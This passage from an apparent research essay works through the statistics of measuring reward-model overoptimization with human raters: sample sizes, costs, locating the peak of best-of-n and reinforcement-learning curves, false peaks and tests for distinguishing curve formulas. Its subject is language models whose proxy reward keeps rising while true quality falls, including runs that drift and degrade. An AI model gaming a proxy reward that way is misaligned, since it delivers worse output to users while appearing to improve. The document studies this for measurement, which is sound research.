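| 20 | about 2,190 | 110 |
| 10 | no number is enough | – |

With ten raters, the average of their personal win rates has a standard error of 1.6 points, no matter how many judgments each rater makes. For 90% power, the margin must be 3.24 standard errors, or 5.1 points.

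Lee found almost no correlation between judgments that share a prompt, but more than 99.9% of the Arena prompts appeared just once for a given pair of models, so there were few such judgments to compare. Lee didn't test for correlation between judgments by the same rater. That correlation may matter little on a public website with many voters, but it matters in studies with a small team of contractors, such as WebGPT, where five people supplied about half the data.

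### Choosing the prompts

If some kinds of prompt reveal a difference between two models better than others, a researcher might save money by concentrating on those. Lee proves a limit on this strategy. Suppose prompts fall into types, where type i makes up a share wᵢ of the prompts and has margin δᵢ. The information in one judgment is roughly proportional to δᵢ², so Nᵢ judgments on each type give a total roughly proportional to the sum of Nᵢδᵢ². In the worst case, all the signal lies in the type with the smallest Nᵢ/wᵢ, the fewest judgments relative to its share. Dividing the judgments in proportion to the shares gives the best protection against this case because it makes the ratio equal for every type.

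This guarantee covers the worst case, and a researcher who knows where the signal is may do better with another strategy. If the margin is about the same size on every type, the total is the same however one divides the judgments, so reallocating them can't make up for having too few. If a few types hold most of the signal, it helps to spend a small part of the budget finding them and the rest on judging them.

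Lee tested this two-stage approach by resampling existing votes. It gave no average improvement on Chatbot Arena, where Lee grouped prompts coarsely, for example by language. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, still far too low to be useful.

The other option is to choose the prompts in advance. Lee found that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench, for pairs of models that appear in both. Lee credits MT-Bench's curated questions with making differences easier to detect. In random samples of 100 judgments, the median observed margin was 9.3 standard errors on MT-Bench and 6.1 on Arena.

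The 1.5 may exaggerate the benefit. Arena prompts almost never repeat, so each prompt's win rate is 0% or 100%, and the variance between prompts includes all the rater noise. Several people judged each MT-Bench question, which averages out some of that noise. Adding the variance within prompts to the variance between them gives 0.102 for Arena and 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.26. In Lee's full set of pairs, the typical margins were also slightly smaller on MT-Bench than on Arena.

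Even if curated prompts bring a real gain, they change what the study measures. A win rate on selected questions describes how much optimization helped on those questions, not on the mix of requests that users send. If the selected prompts made margins 1.5 times as large, the worked curve's peak gain would be 22.5 points instead of 15. The peak could also move, since the reward model may fail sooner on some kinds of prompt than on others. Lee warns that margins from curated benchmarks may not carry over to open-ended use. A random sample from a fixed, published set of prompts is safer for fitting a curve, and every point should use the same set.

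### Differences between training runs

More judgments make the estimate of a model's win rate more precise, but they don't measure how much the win rate would change if the researchers trained the model again. A random seed determines the random choices in reinforcement learning, such as the order of the data, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different models.

Results sometimes vary little between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the pass rate was below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models.

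Overoptimization can make the differences between training runs much larger. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the summarization experiment of Stiennon and colleagues with four seeds for each of three model sizes. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and began to run words together in their summaries. A GPT model acting as judge preferred these two models' summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. All four runs used a KL penalty of 0.05, and a similar 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by Stiennon and colleagues with the same penalty ended at 19 nats. Plotting each run at its own distance d accounts for part of this spread, but the differences that remain between runs at the same distance are still errors in the curve.

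Suppose that win rates at a given distance vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is between these two examples. With 1,050 judgments on a single run, the judgment error is 1.5 points and the total error is √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.4 points. Unlimited judgments on the same run would only reduce the total error to 3 points. Dividing the 1,050 judgments among four runs reduces it to about 2.2 points at no extra rating cost, although each extra run has to be trained.

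This error matters when fitting a formula, because the formula describes the average effect of a given amount of optimization. A developer who only wants to choose between two finished models can ignore it, because the choice concerns just those two models.

Changing the seed alone may not capture all the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training agents to use graphical interfaces, combined three independent draws of training data with eight seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. This suggests collecting or resampling the reward model's training comparisons for each replicate of an overoptimization curve, as well as changing the seed.

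Best-of-n sampling avoids the reinforcement-learning run but still depends on one trained reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data, because data order and initial weights affected the results. A best-of-n curve from a reward model chosen this way describes one of the better models the procedure produces. The curve for a typical model may peak earlier and lower.

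## How precisely can human judgments locate the peak?

A few hundred judgments can be enough to show that quality falls after some point, but locating the peak takes many more because the curve is nearly flat there. Assuming a formula for the whole curve avoids most of the extra judgments, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how accurate the formula is.

### Showing that quality falls

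On the best-of-n form of the worked curve, a model at twice the peak distance has lost the entire 15-point gain. If raters compare it directly with the peak model, 117 judgments give a 90% chance of detecting the drop.

A researcher can show that quality fell without knowing which model is at the peak. If a model loses to a less optimized one, quality fell somewhere between them. For example, a model at half the peak distance would beat one at twice the peak distance by 11.25 points, which takes about 210 judgments to detect. But models at 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak distance are equally good on this form, so comparing them would not reveal the fall, however many judgments were collected.

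Showing both a rise and a fall requires two significant comparisons. With 117 judgments per comparison, both reach significance only about 81% of the time. Increasing this to 145 judgments per comparison brings the joint power back to 90%.

Two such results still leave open whether the curve has one peak or several. For best-of-n, theory can limit the number of peaks. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are ranked by proxy reward, and let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at percentile u. The gold reward of best-of-n is then the average of Q(u), weighted by the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ that also gives the KL formula. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this average, as n grows, never has more turning points than Q. Gold reward can therefore fall as n grows only if Q falls over some range of percentiles. If Q rises and then falls once, the best-of-n curve has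 at most one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also proves, under stated conditions, that the true reward has at most one interior turning point.

By the same theory, a study whose curve is still rising at n = 64 can't rule out a fall at larger n. Best-of-n mostly selects answers from about the top 1/n of the ranking, so a flaw confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

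With some reward models, performance may not fall within the range of n that a study can afford to test. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with automatically checkable answers, for n up to 32. Performance clearly rose and then fell in only one of the 65 model-task pairs, and it got worse as soon as n exceeded 1 in three others. All four pairs involved the same programming task.

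### Locating the peak without a formula

Near the peak, the best-of-n form loses very little. A model at distance (1 + e)d* has a gold reward of

H(1 + e)(1 − e) = H(1 − e²),

so it falls short of the peak by only e²H. Overshooting the peak distance by 20% costs 4% of the gain, or 0.6 points on the worked curve. By the sample-size rule, distinguishing this model from the peak model takes

n ≈ 2.63/(H²e⁴)

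judgments. Halving e multiplies the sample by 16. Halving the peak gain H multiplies it by 4.

The reinforcement-learning form is even flatter. Near its peak the loss is about e²H/2, which multiplies the sample by another four.

| Distance of the second model | Loss, best-of-n form | Judgments | Loss, reinforcement-learning form | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d* | 15 points | 117 | 5.8 points | about 780 |
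| 1.5d* | 3.75 points | 1,870 | 1.6 points | about 10,000 |
| 1.2d* | 0.6 points | 73,000 | 0.28 points | about 330,000 |
| 1.1d* | 0.15 points | 1.2 million | 0.07 points | about 5 million |

If the curve has a single peak, and two models both lose to a third model between them, the peak lies between those two. Suppose the middle model is at the peak. Placing the peak between 0.5d* and 1.5d* then takes two comparisons of 1,870 judgments each, which would cost about $9,000 with general raters or $94,000 with specialists. Narrowing the range to 0.8d* to 1.2d* takes 146,000 judgments in total, which would cost about $365,000 with general raters or $3.7 million with specialists.

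Even the narrower range is wide in terms of n. If the true peak were at n = 8, the range would run from about n = 5 to n = 14. For a peak at n = 64, it would run from about 20 to 260.

Economists face the same problem when they test for U-shaped relationships. A common test divides the data into groups and checks whether each group differs from the next. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, points out that this test has low power around the turning point, because a real U is flat there and neighboring groups are nearly equal.

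Better designs need fewer observations, but locating the peak precisely still takes many. Belitser, Ghosal and van Zanten (2012), in *Optimal two-stage procedures for estimating location and size of the maximum*, review the best rates that any method can achieve when the curve's formula is unknown, which depend on how smooth the curve is. For a curve with two derivatives, the error in the location shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many observations, just as in the direct comparisons. For a curve with three derivatives, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes 8 times as many. The height of the peak is much easier to estimate, since its error can shrink as n^(−1/2), the ordinary rate for an average.

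Reaching these rates requires choosing later measurements based on earlier ones. If a researcher fixes an evenly spaced grid of distances in advance, the error in the peak's location shrinks only as n^(−1/5) for a curve with two derivatives, so halving the error takes 32 times as many observations. Belitser and colleagues propose a two-stage design that comes close to the rates possible when each measurement can depend on all earlier ones. The researcher takes some of the observations on a coarse grid and the rest near the apparent peak, then fits a polynomial there.

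Because the curve is smooth, researchers can locate the peak by comparing models on opposite sides of it. Suppose a researcher guesses that the peak is at 1.2d* and tests models 0.5d* to either side, at 0.7d* and 1.7d*. If the curve is symmetric and the guess is right, the two models should tie. Since the peak is actually at d*, the model at 0.7d* wins by 6 points, which takes only about 730 judgments to detect, one hundredth of the 73,000 above. The gap between the two models grows in proportion to the error in the guess, whereas the loss from missing the peak grows with the square of the error. This method assumes that the curve is symmetric, and the reinforcement-learning form is not.

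A developer who only wants a good model has little need to find the exact peak, because the curve is flat near the top. Stopping 20% too early or too late lowers the win rate by 0.6 points, which few users would notice. The exact location matters more for testing the scaling formulas, because Gao and colleagues use them to predict how the peak moves as the reward model grows.

### Locating the peak with a formula

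Suppose a researcher assumes the best-of-n form and measures the gain over the starting model at two distances, d₁ and 2d₁. Call the measured gains g₁ and g₂. Solving R(d) = d(α − βd) for the two coefficients and substituting them into d* = α/(2β) gives the estimated peak:

d₁ × (4g₁ − g₂)/(4g₁ − 2g₂)

If d₁ happens to be the true peak distance, the true gains are H and 0, and the formula gives d₁.

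The delta method estimates the error of a result like this one by treating the formula as a straight line near the true values. A small error in g₁ has no effect to first order, because with g₂ = 0 the fraction equals 1 whatever the value of g₁. A small error in g₂ shifts the estimate by that error divided by 4H. The standard error of the peak, as a fraction of d*, is therefore

(standard error of the win rate at 2d*)/(4H).

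With 70 judgments at 2d*, the standard error of the win rate is 6 points. Dividing by 4 × 15 points gives a standard error of 10% for the peak's location, or a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20%. About 180 judgments would be enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 20% error in the location, the standard that led to 73,000 judgments in a direct comparison.

The assumed formula puts the peak at exactly half the distance at which the gain returns to zero. The curve is steep at that zero crossing, so raters can locate it easily, and the formula converts it into an estimate of the peak. If the true curve has a different shape, the interval for the peak can be narrow and still miss it.

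The peak of the reinforcement-learning form can also be estimated from the point where gain returns to zero, which is at 2.72d*. The curve is less steep there than the best-of-n curve is at its zero, so the same precision takes about 2.2 times as many judgments.

Precision depends heavily on having a model well past the peak. With models at d* and 1.5d*, reaching the same standard error takes 11 times as many judgments per model. With models at 0.5d* and d*, it takes 100 times as many, because the data contain no decline and the peak has to be estimated from a slight bend in the rising curve. Getting far past the peak is hard with best-of-n. If the peak is at n = 64, reaching 1.5d* takes n of about 3,400, and 2d* is impractical.

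Concentrating judgments on a few distances is usually efficient once the formula is settled. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they use a fitted curve to estimate the dose that causes a given level of harm. Dette, Pepelyshev and Wong (2009), in *Optimal designs for dose-finding experiments in toxicity studies*, found that the best designs for their model used only two or three doses. A design with five evenly spaced doses was about half as efficient, so it would need roughly twice as many animals for the same precision. The best designs depend on a prior guess at the curve's parameters, and a researcher planning an overoptimization study would also need a rough idea of d* in advance. With only two distances, there would also be no data left to check the formula itself.

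### Why the interval can be unbounded

The delta method understates uncertainty about the peak's location in small samples. The peak estimate is a ratio whose denominator, β, measures how much the curve bends. If the data can't rule out β = 0, the curve could be a straight line with no peak, or its peak could be arbitrarily far away.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains the standard solution, Fieller's theorem. The interval contains every ratio ρ for which the numerator minus ρ times the denominator does not differ significantly from zero. When the denominator is clearly different from zero, the interval has two ends. Otherwise, it either has no upper limit or includes every value.

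In the two-point example, suppose that 70 judgments at each distance produce exactly the true gains, 15 points and 0. The delta method gives an interval for the peak from 0.80d* to 1.20d*, while Fieller's theorem gives 0.81d* to 1.83d*. The lower limits nearly agree because the data rule out a much earlier peak. The upper limits differ because a slightly straighter curve, also consistent with the data, would put the peak much further out. Bringing Fieller's upper limit down to 1.20d* takes about 175 judgments at each distance.

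With 70 judgments per distance, random variation would leave the bend statistically insignificant in about 39% of studies, and the confidence intervals for the peak in those studies would be unbounded. With 175 per distance, this would happen in about 6% of studies. That is 350 judgments in total, still far fewer than the 146,000 needed without a formula.

Franz cites proofs that a reliable method for putting limits on a ratio must sometimes give an unbounded interval, because a method that always gives finite limits can miss the true value far more often than it should. Publishing the estimate only when its interval is finite causes the same problem. The ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes the ratio on random resamples of the data, also fails when the denominator may be close to zero.

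*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, estimates how large n must be for best-of-n to match a model trained by reinforcement learning, testing n up to 32. If the best-of-n curve fails to catch up in more than 2.5% of resamples, the paper gives the upper end of the interval as "> 32". A study of overoptimization could likewise give the upper end of its interval for the peak as "beyond the largest distance tested".

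Estimates of the bend from real human ratings can be very uncertain. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) models the gain as A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. This is the best-of-n form with α = A and β = −B. The paper estimates both coefficients from items that several people rated, by calculating how average human-rated quality would change if items with high proxy scores became slightly more common.

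In Choi and colleagues' data, the interval for B included zero in 25% to 53% of splits, though the estimate rarely changed sign. For one set of summaries, a second expert rating of each item cut the average error in B by about 30%. They checked their predictions only up to 0.1 nats, or a distance of 0.32, while a best-of-n curve that peaks at n = 8 has its peak at a distance of 1.1. They say that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off and doesn't predict an eventual decline.

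### False peaks

If we rate several models and pick the one with the highest win rate as the peak, the choice depends partly on sampling luck. Suppose raters compare each of five models with the starting model 100 times, and the models lie at 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4 times d*. The true win rates range from 62.6% to 65%, but each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The model at the true peak has the highest measured win rate only 27% of the time, as often as the two outermost models combined, which are each 40% away from the peak.

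The winner's measured win rate averages about 70%, although no model's true rate is above 65%. This error, called the winner's curse, would add about a third to the estimated peak gain. *Valuing Winners* (2026) presents three definitions of its size. One compares the winner's estimate with the highest true value, a gap of about 4.8 points here. Another compares the estimate with the winner's own true value, a gap of about 5.7 points. The harm to a developer who simply uses the winning model is smaller than either gap, because that model's true win rate averages 64.1%, less than a point below the best available.

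Collecting fresh judgments for the winner alone removes the bias in its height, but doesn't correct its location. The location is also biased if the tested models are unevenly spread around the peak. If most of them lie beyond the peak, the winner will tend to lie beyond it too. As an alternative to fresh judgments, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a correction that gives valid intervals for the winner's performance and for which candidate is truly best.

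False peaks also appear without human raters. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 math problems, then used two reward models to select among them, with the question intact, missing, masked or shuffled. In five of the eight cases, accuracy appeared to peak before n = 256. Only one of the five declines, a 6-point drop from a peak at n = 4, had a 95% interval that excluded zero after allowing for the peak having been picked from the data. Another curve appeared to peak at n = 64 and then lose 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

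In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, accuracy on one type of prompt peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32. Confirming a difference of that size in human win rates would take about 73,000 judgments.

### Tests for a rise and fall

Fitting a curve can create a peak too. The best-of-n form has a peak whenever β is positive, even if the data never decline. Suppose a model has gained 10 points at a distance of 1 and 15 at a distance of 2. The fitted curve peaks at 2.5 and returns to zero gain at 5, but the data are equally consistent with a gain that levels off at 15 points or keeps rising slowly.

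Researchers often conclude that a relationship is U-shaped, or an inverted U, because the squared term in a quadratic regression is statistically significant. In some realistic simulations in *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), this test always indicated a U-shape where there was none. It can even indicate an inverted U for a logarithm, which never turns down. The risk is serious here because a reward that rises steeply and then levels off looks like a logarithm, and the theoretical limits of Aouad and colleagues describe the same shape.

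In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a study that claimed creativity at work peaks at moderate use of AI. The squared term was significant, but 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. The regression fitted the steep rise at the low end, which forced its parabola to turn down at the high end. When Simonsohn dropped the workers at the low end, the inverted U disappeared. An overoptimization study that collects most of its judgments on lightly optimized models could find a false peak in the same way.

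*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) offers a stricter test within the quadratic model. The test finds an inverted U only if the fitted curve slopes significantly upward at the lowest value in the data and significantly downward at the highest, each by an ordinary one-sided test. Equivalently, at the 5% level, the 90% Fieller interval for the peak must lie entirely within the range of the data.

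One example uses 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. The squared term had a t-statistic of 2.89, but the downward slope at the highest income had a t-statistic of only 1.85. The inverted U was still statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, but the evidence for it was weaker than the usual test of the squared term suggested. The Fieller interval for the peak ran from 7.44 to 9.58 in log income, slightly wider than the delta method's 7.73 to 9.47.

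In the two-point example, about 150 judgments at each distance give a 90% chance of passing the test for a downward slope at 2d*. The upward slope at the start is easier to confirm. Simonsohn objects that the test is valid only if the true curve is quadratic, which researchers usually can't verify. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues' advance prediction gives this assumption some support, but only with a synthetic gold reward model.

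Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, does not make that assumption. It splits the data at a break point and fits separate straight lines to the low and high values. It finds a U-shape or an inverted U only if the slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each estimates the average slope in its region. An algorithm chooses the break point to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In the creativity study, this test found no significant inverted U (p = 0.81). A reader later found a case in which unequal noise in the two regions raised the false-positive rate to about 20%, and Simonsohn recommended standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

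With only a few optimized models, the two-lines test is similar to the direct comparisons at the start of this section. If there are two models on each side of the break, each line's slope depends only on the difference between two win rates. The test therefore shares the main weakness of those comparisons, which is that if the models on the falling side are all close to the peak, the decline between them is too small to detect. Including a model far past the peak makes the test much more powerful.

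Wood (2012), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models*, suggests a way to report weak evidence without a yes-or-no answer. In a study of staff turnover and company performance, neither coefficient of the quadratic was significant. Wood refitted the curve to 1,000 resamples of the data, and 67% of the fitted curves were inverted Us. The same method can give the share of resamples whose peak falls within a chosen range, such as the distances the raters judged. These percentages assume that the curve is quadratic.

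## Can human judgments tell one formula from another?

Gao and colleagues used synthetic gold scores to fit one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning. It is still an open question whether human-rated curves follow the same formulas. The best-of-n formula is quadratic in d and the reinforcement learning formula contains a logarithm, so we call them the "quadratic form" and the "logarithmic form" here, whichever method produced the curve.

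The choice of formula matters most when researchers infer the peak from another part of the curve. If raters find that the gain vanishes at some distance, the quadratic form puts the peak at half that distance and the logarithmic form puts it at 1/e, or about 0.37, of that distance. In KL divergence, which is the square of the distance, the two peaks differ by a factor of (e/2)², about 1.85. For example, if the gain vanished near n = 335, the quadratic form would put the best setting at n = 8 and the logarithmic form at about n = 4.

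A developer who relied on the wrong form would lose only about 1 point of win rate, because both curves are flat near the top. The forms differ far more at twice the peak distance, where a model has lost its entire gain under the quadratic form but keeps 61% of it under the logarithmic form.

### A test with three models

The test starts by dividing the gain R by the distance d. For the quadratic form, R/d = α − βd, which is a straight line when plotted against d. For the logarithmic form, R/d = α − β log d, which is a straight line when plotted against log d.

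Now choose three distances that double each time: d₁, 2d₁ and 4d₁. They are evenly spaced in log d, so under the logarithmic form the middle value of R/d is exactly the average of the outer two. Writing that as an equation and multiplying by d₁ gives

R(d₁) − R(2d₁) + R(4d₁)/4 = 0

for every α and β. Statisticians call a weighted sum like this a contrast, and its weights here are 1, −1 and 0.25. Under the quadratic form the same sum equals −βd₁². On the worked curve, with models at 0.5, 1 and 2 times d*, its size is a quarter of the peak gain H, or 3.75 points.

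| Distance | Weight | Gain, quadratic form | Gain, logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5d* | 1 | 11.25 points | 12.7 points |
| d* | −1 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2d* | 0.25 | 0 | 9.2 points |
| Weighted sum | | −3.75 points | 0 |

The researcher then tests whether the measured sum differs from zero. If raters judge each model against the starting model n times, the variance of the sum is (0.25/n) × (1² + 1² + 0.25²), or 0.516/n. For 90% power, 3.75 points must be at least 3.24 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 1.16 points. This requires about 3,850 judgments per model, or 11,600 in total.

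An equal split assigns too many judgments to the furthest model, whose weight is small. The best split is proportional to the size of the weights, with 4,200 judgments for each of the first two models and 1,050 for the third. This reduces the total to about 9,500 judgments, which cost about $24,000 with general raters or $240,000 with specialists.

The sample must be large because α and β are free parameters. If the quadratic form is true, a logarithmic curve with suitable α and β can still pass within 1.7 percentage points of all three win rates. That curve peaks at 0.77d*, so a study too small to reject it could lead to an estimated peak 23% too early.

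Raters can make fewer judgments if they compare two of the models directly, because the first two terms of the sum are a difference between those models. About 2,300 judgments on that pair, plus 600 between the furthest model and the starting model, give the same power as the 9,500. This works only if the margin in a direct comparison equals the difference between the two gains. That may not hold if raters use different criteria for close pairs than for lopsided ones.

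A non-significant result does not confirm the logarithmic form, because that form is the test's null hypothesis. Rejecting the quadratic form when the logarithmic one is true requires a different contrast, with weights 2, −1.5 and 0.25, and about 13,700 judgments against the starting model.

### Where to put the models

The signal in the first test is βd₁², so it grows with the square of the distances, and the required sample is inversely proportional to their fourth power. If the furthest model is at 1.5d* instead of 2d*, with the others at half and a quarter of its distance, the test needs 30,000 judgments instead of 9,500. If no model is past the peak, it needs about 150,000.

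The researcher has to choose the distances before knowing d*. A bad guess reduces power, but it doesn't cause false alarms because the contrast is zero under the logarithmic form wherever the peak is. If the true peak is 20% further out than planned, the required sample roughly doubles. *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models* (Flournoy, May and Tommasi, 2018) describes a common remedy, which is to run a small first stage, estimate the curve, and use the estimate to choose the distances for the second stage. In the paper's simulations, this did better than a design based on a fixed guess in some scenarios but not all.

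In theory, placing the three models at other positions would require fewer judgments. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, proved that the most powerful design for telling two curves apart puts its points where the best-fitting version of the rival curve differs most from the true one. If the quadratic form is true and the models go no further than 2d*, those points are at about 0.19, 1.26 and 2 times d*, and the total drops from 9,500 judgments to about 3,900.

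Much of that saving comes from the model at 0.19d*, where the logarithmic form is probably wrong because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Choi and colleagues show that a real curve should start with a finite slope. They model gentle optimization as reweighting answers towards high proxy scores, which is the best way to raise proxy reward under a KL limit. The gain then starts with a slope of √2·ρσ against d, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and human-rated quality and σ is the standard deviation of that quality. Since ρ is at most 1, the slope can't exceed √2·σ, a limit that Aouad and colleagues derive by another route. A study with a model very close to the origin could therefore reject the logarithmic form because of its initial slope alone, without providing evidence about the peak or the decline.

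Plain best-of-n can't reach that region. For a curve that peaks at n = 64, best-of-2 is already beyond 0.19d*. A researcher could get closer by returning the best-of-2 answer only part of the time.

Gao and colleagues also tried a family of curves that avoids the infinite slope, d(α − βd^γ), with γ as a third free parameter. Setting γ = 1 gives the quadratic form. As γ approaches 0, the family approaches the logarithmic form, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d. Their best fits for reinforcement learning had small values of γ. Choosing between the two formulas therefore means estimating γ, and human judgments give an imprecise estimate. If the quadratic form is true, the 9,500-judgment design estimates γ with a standard error of about 0.4, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7.

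### Testing a prediction fixed in advance

The test is far cheaper if the researcher fixes both curves beforehand. If the location and height of the peak are already known, neither formula has any parameters left to fit, and they predict win rates of 50% and 59.2% at 2d*. Distinguishing two fixed values 9.2 points apart takes 2.63/0.092², or about 310 judgments. That costs about $5,400 with general raters and $14,000 with specialists, including researcher time, which a small study spreads over few judgments.

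| Distance | Quadratic form | Logarithmic form | Judgments to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2d* | 55.4% | 57.8% | 4,450 |
| 0.5d* | 61.3% | 62.7% | 12,500 |
| 1.5d* | 61.3% | 63.4% | 5,800 |
| 2d* | 50% | 59.2% | 310 |

When α and β are free, fitting them reduces the gap from 9.2 points to 1.7 at each of three models. Because the gap is about 5.5 times smaller, the sample has to be about 30 times larger to tell the formulas apart. Gao and colleagues' advance prediction for best-of-n relied on the same principle.

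The saving depends on knowing where the peak is. If the true peak is 23% further out than the researcher believes, the model thought to be at 2d* is really at 1.62d*. The quadratic form gives a 59.2% win rate there, the same as the logarithmic form gives at 2d*. If the logarithmic form is true but the peak is 26% closer than believed, the win rate is 50%, as the quadratic form predicted. Placing the peak within 20% by direct comparison, without a formula, would take about 146,000 judgments, so in practice the researcher would have to take the peak from a synthetic gold model. A single surprising win rate then couldn't show whether the formula is wrong or the peak for human raters is somewhere else.

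An error in the distance has the same effect. For best-of-n, the usual KL formula gives only an upper bound, which can overstate the divergence more as n rises. A best-of-n model that seems to be at 2d* may be closer to the starting model, which would make the decline look gentler than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for this using the starting model's probability of the selected answer. It closely matched the exact divergence in their numerical tests.

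### Converting rewards to win rates

The formulas describe average gold reward, but raters' choices give win rates. The Bradley–Terry model links the two with an S-shaped curve, which bends away from a straight line as win rates move away from 50%.

This hardly matters on the worked curve. If the logarithmic form holds exactly for the log odds, the contrast in win rates is 0.2 points instead of zero, while the test is designed to detect a contrast of 3.75 points. If the peak win rate were 80%, the contrast would be 1.4 points, and a large study could reject a true formula because of the bend. Converting each win rate to log odds before computing the contrast removes this error.

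Gao and colleagues express gold reward in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, so a study would have to estimate how many log odds of human preference correspond to one standard deviation. This scale factor multiplies α and β equally, so it changes the predicted height of the peak but not its position.

A harder problem is that the win rate averages win probabilities across prompts, and these level off as reward gains grow, while the gold reward averages the gains themselves. A model that gains 0.62 log odds on every prompt wins 65% of judgments. A model that gains four times as much on a quarter of the prompts, and nothing on the rest, has the same average reward but wins only 60.6%. If stronger optimization concentrates the gains on fewer prompts, the win-rate curve will bend down sooner than the reward curve, and converting the overall win rate to log odds won't correct this.

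Win rates also have a ceiling. When a proxy ranks answers exactly as raters do, best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons with the starting model, by the bound of Beirami and colleagues. At that bound, the win rate is 80% at n = 4, 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.9% at n = 1,000, and it never falls as n grows. Yet a quadratic form fitted to these margins at n = 2, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000 peaks at about n = 330, inside the range of the data, so the ceiling alone produces apparent overoptimization.

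### Many shapes fit noisy data

Studies with automated judges have also had trouble telling formulas apart. Rafailov and colleagues could not distinguish the two forms, although a third formula, quadratic in KL divergence, had twice the typical error of the logarithmic form. GPT-4 judged 256 prompts for each model at seven KL penalty settings, or about 1,800 judgments per curve. A curve like the one in the worked example would need several times as many.

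Aouad and colleagues had much more data, with a gold model scoring over a million answers for each proxy. They tested how the peak gain grows with M, the number of training comparisons. For their smallest proxy with noiseless labels, growth with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance and growth with log M explained 99.0%, and a paired test found no difference. With noisy labels, √(log M) explained 95.1% and log M explained 95.4%. Only the larger proxies gave clear evidence for √(log M).

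Choi and colleagues compared curve shapes on real human ratings, up to 0.1 nats. Their two-term quadratic curve predicted held-out gains about as well as a method that assumes quality never falls as the proxy score rises. Over such a short range, allowing the curve to turn down makes almost no difference.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), drawing on *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The quadratic form can produce all four, depending on the signs of α and β, but the logarithmic form always rises and then falls if β is positive, and falls and then rises if β is negative, even if the turn is far beyond the data. A researcher who fits only the logarithmic form will therefore almost always find a turning point.

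Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they fit dose-response curves to noisy data from a few doses. In one method, MCP-Mod, they list several candidate shapes before the trial. *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013) explains that each shape determines the contrast with the most power to distinguish it from a flat response, and that the test uses the largest contrast statistic, corrected for the number of shapes. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) describes an extension to yes-or-no outcomes, which would suit win-or-lose judgments. It also notes that European and American drug regulators recognize the method, and that researchers often average over the candidate models afterwards instead of choosing one. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) warns that power can fall a lot if the true curve resembles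 none of the candidates.

MCP-Mod is mainly used to test whether there is any response at all, which is an easier question. But averaging would also be sensible for overoptimization. A study of a few thousand judgments could report the peak under both forms and include the gap between them in the uncertainty.

Differences between training runs can hide the contrast. If win rates at a given distance vary between reinforcement-learning runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, one run per distance gives the contrast a standard error of 4.3 points from this variation alone, which is larger than the 3.75-point signal. Even with unlimited judgments, 90% power would take about 14 runs per distance. Taking all three models from successive stages of one run would cancel some of this error if runs that do well early also tend to do well later.

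### Testing the trends in α and β

Gao and colleagues also claim that the coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. This smooth change makes the formulas useful for prediction, and testing the claim requires several curves.

If the quadratic form is right and raters measure the gains g₁ and g₂ at d* and 2d*, then β = (2g₁ − g₂)/(2d*²). With N judgments in total, two thirds of them at d*, the standard error of β on the worked curve is about 5β/√N. Reducing it to 10% of β takes about 2,500 judgments.

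Showing that β is half as large for one proxy as for another would take about 2,100 judgments per curve, if both estimates are equally precise. Showing that β changes smoothly with proxy size would take more. The simplest check uses three sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and tests whether the middle β lies on the line between the outer two. Detecting a 20% departure from that line requires a standard error of 5% on each β, or about 10,000 judgments per curve. The total of 30,000 judgments would cost $75,000 with general raters and $750,000 with specialists. Adding a fourth or fifth size would raise the cost, as would varying the amount of training data, where Gao and colleagues found less regular trends even with synthetic gold.

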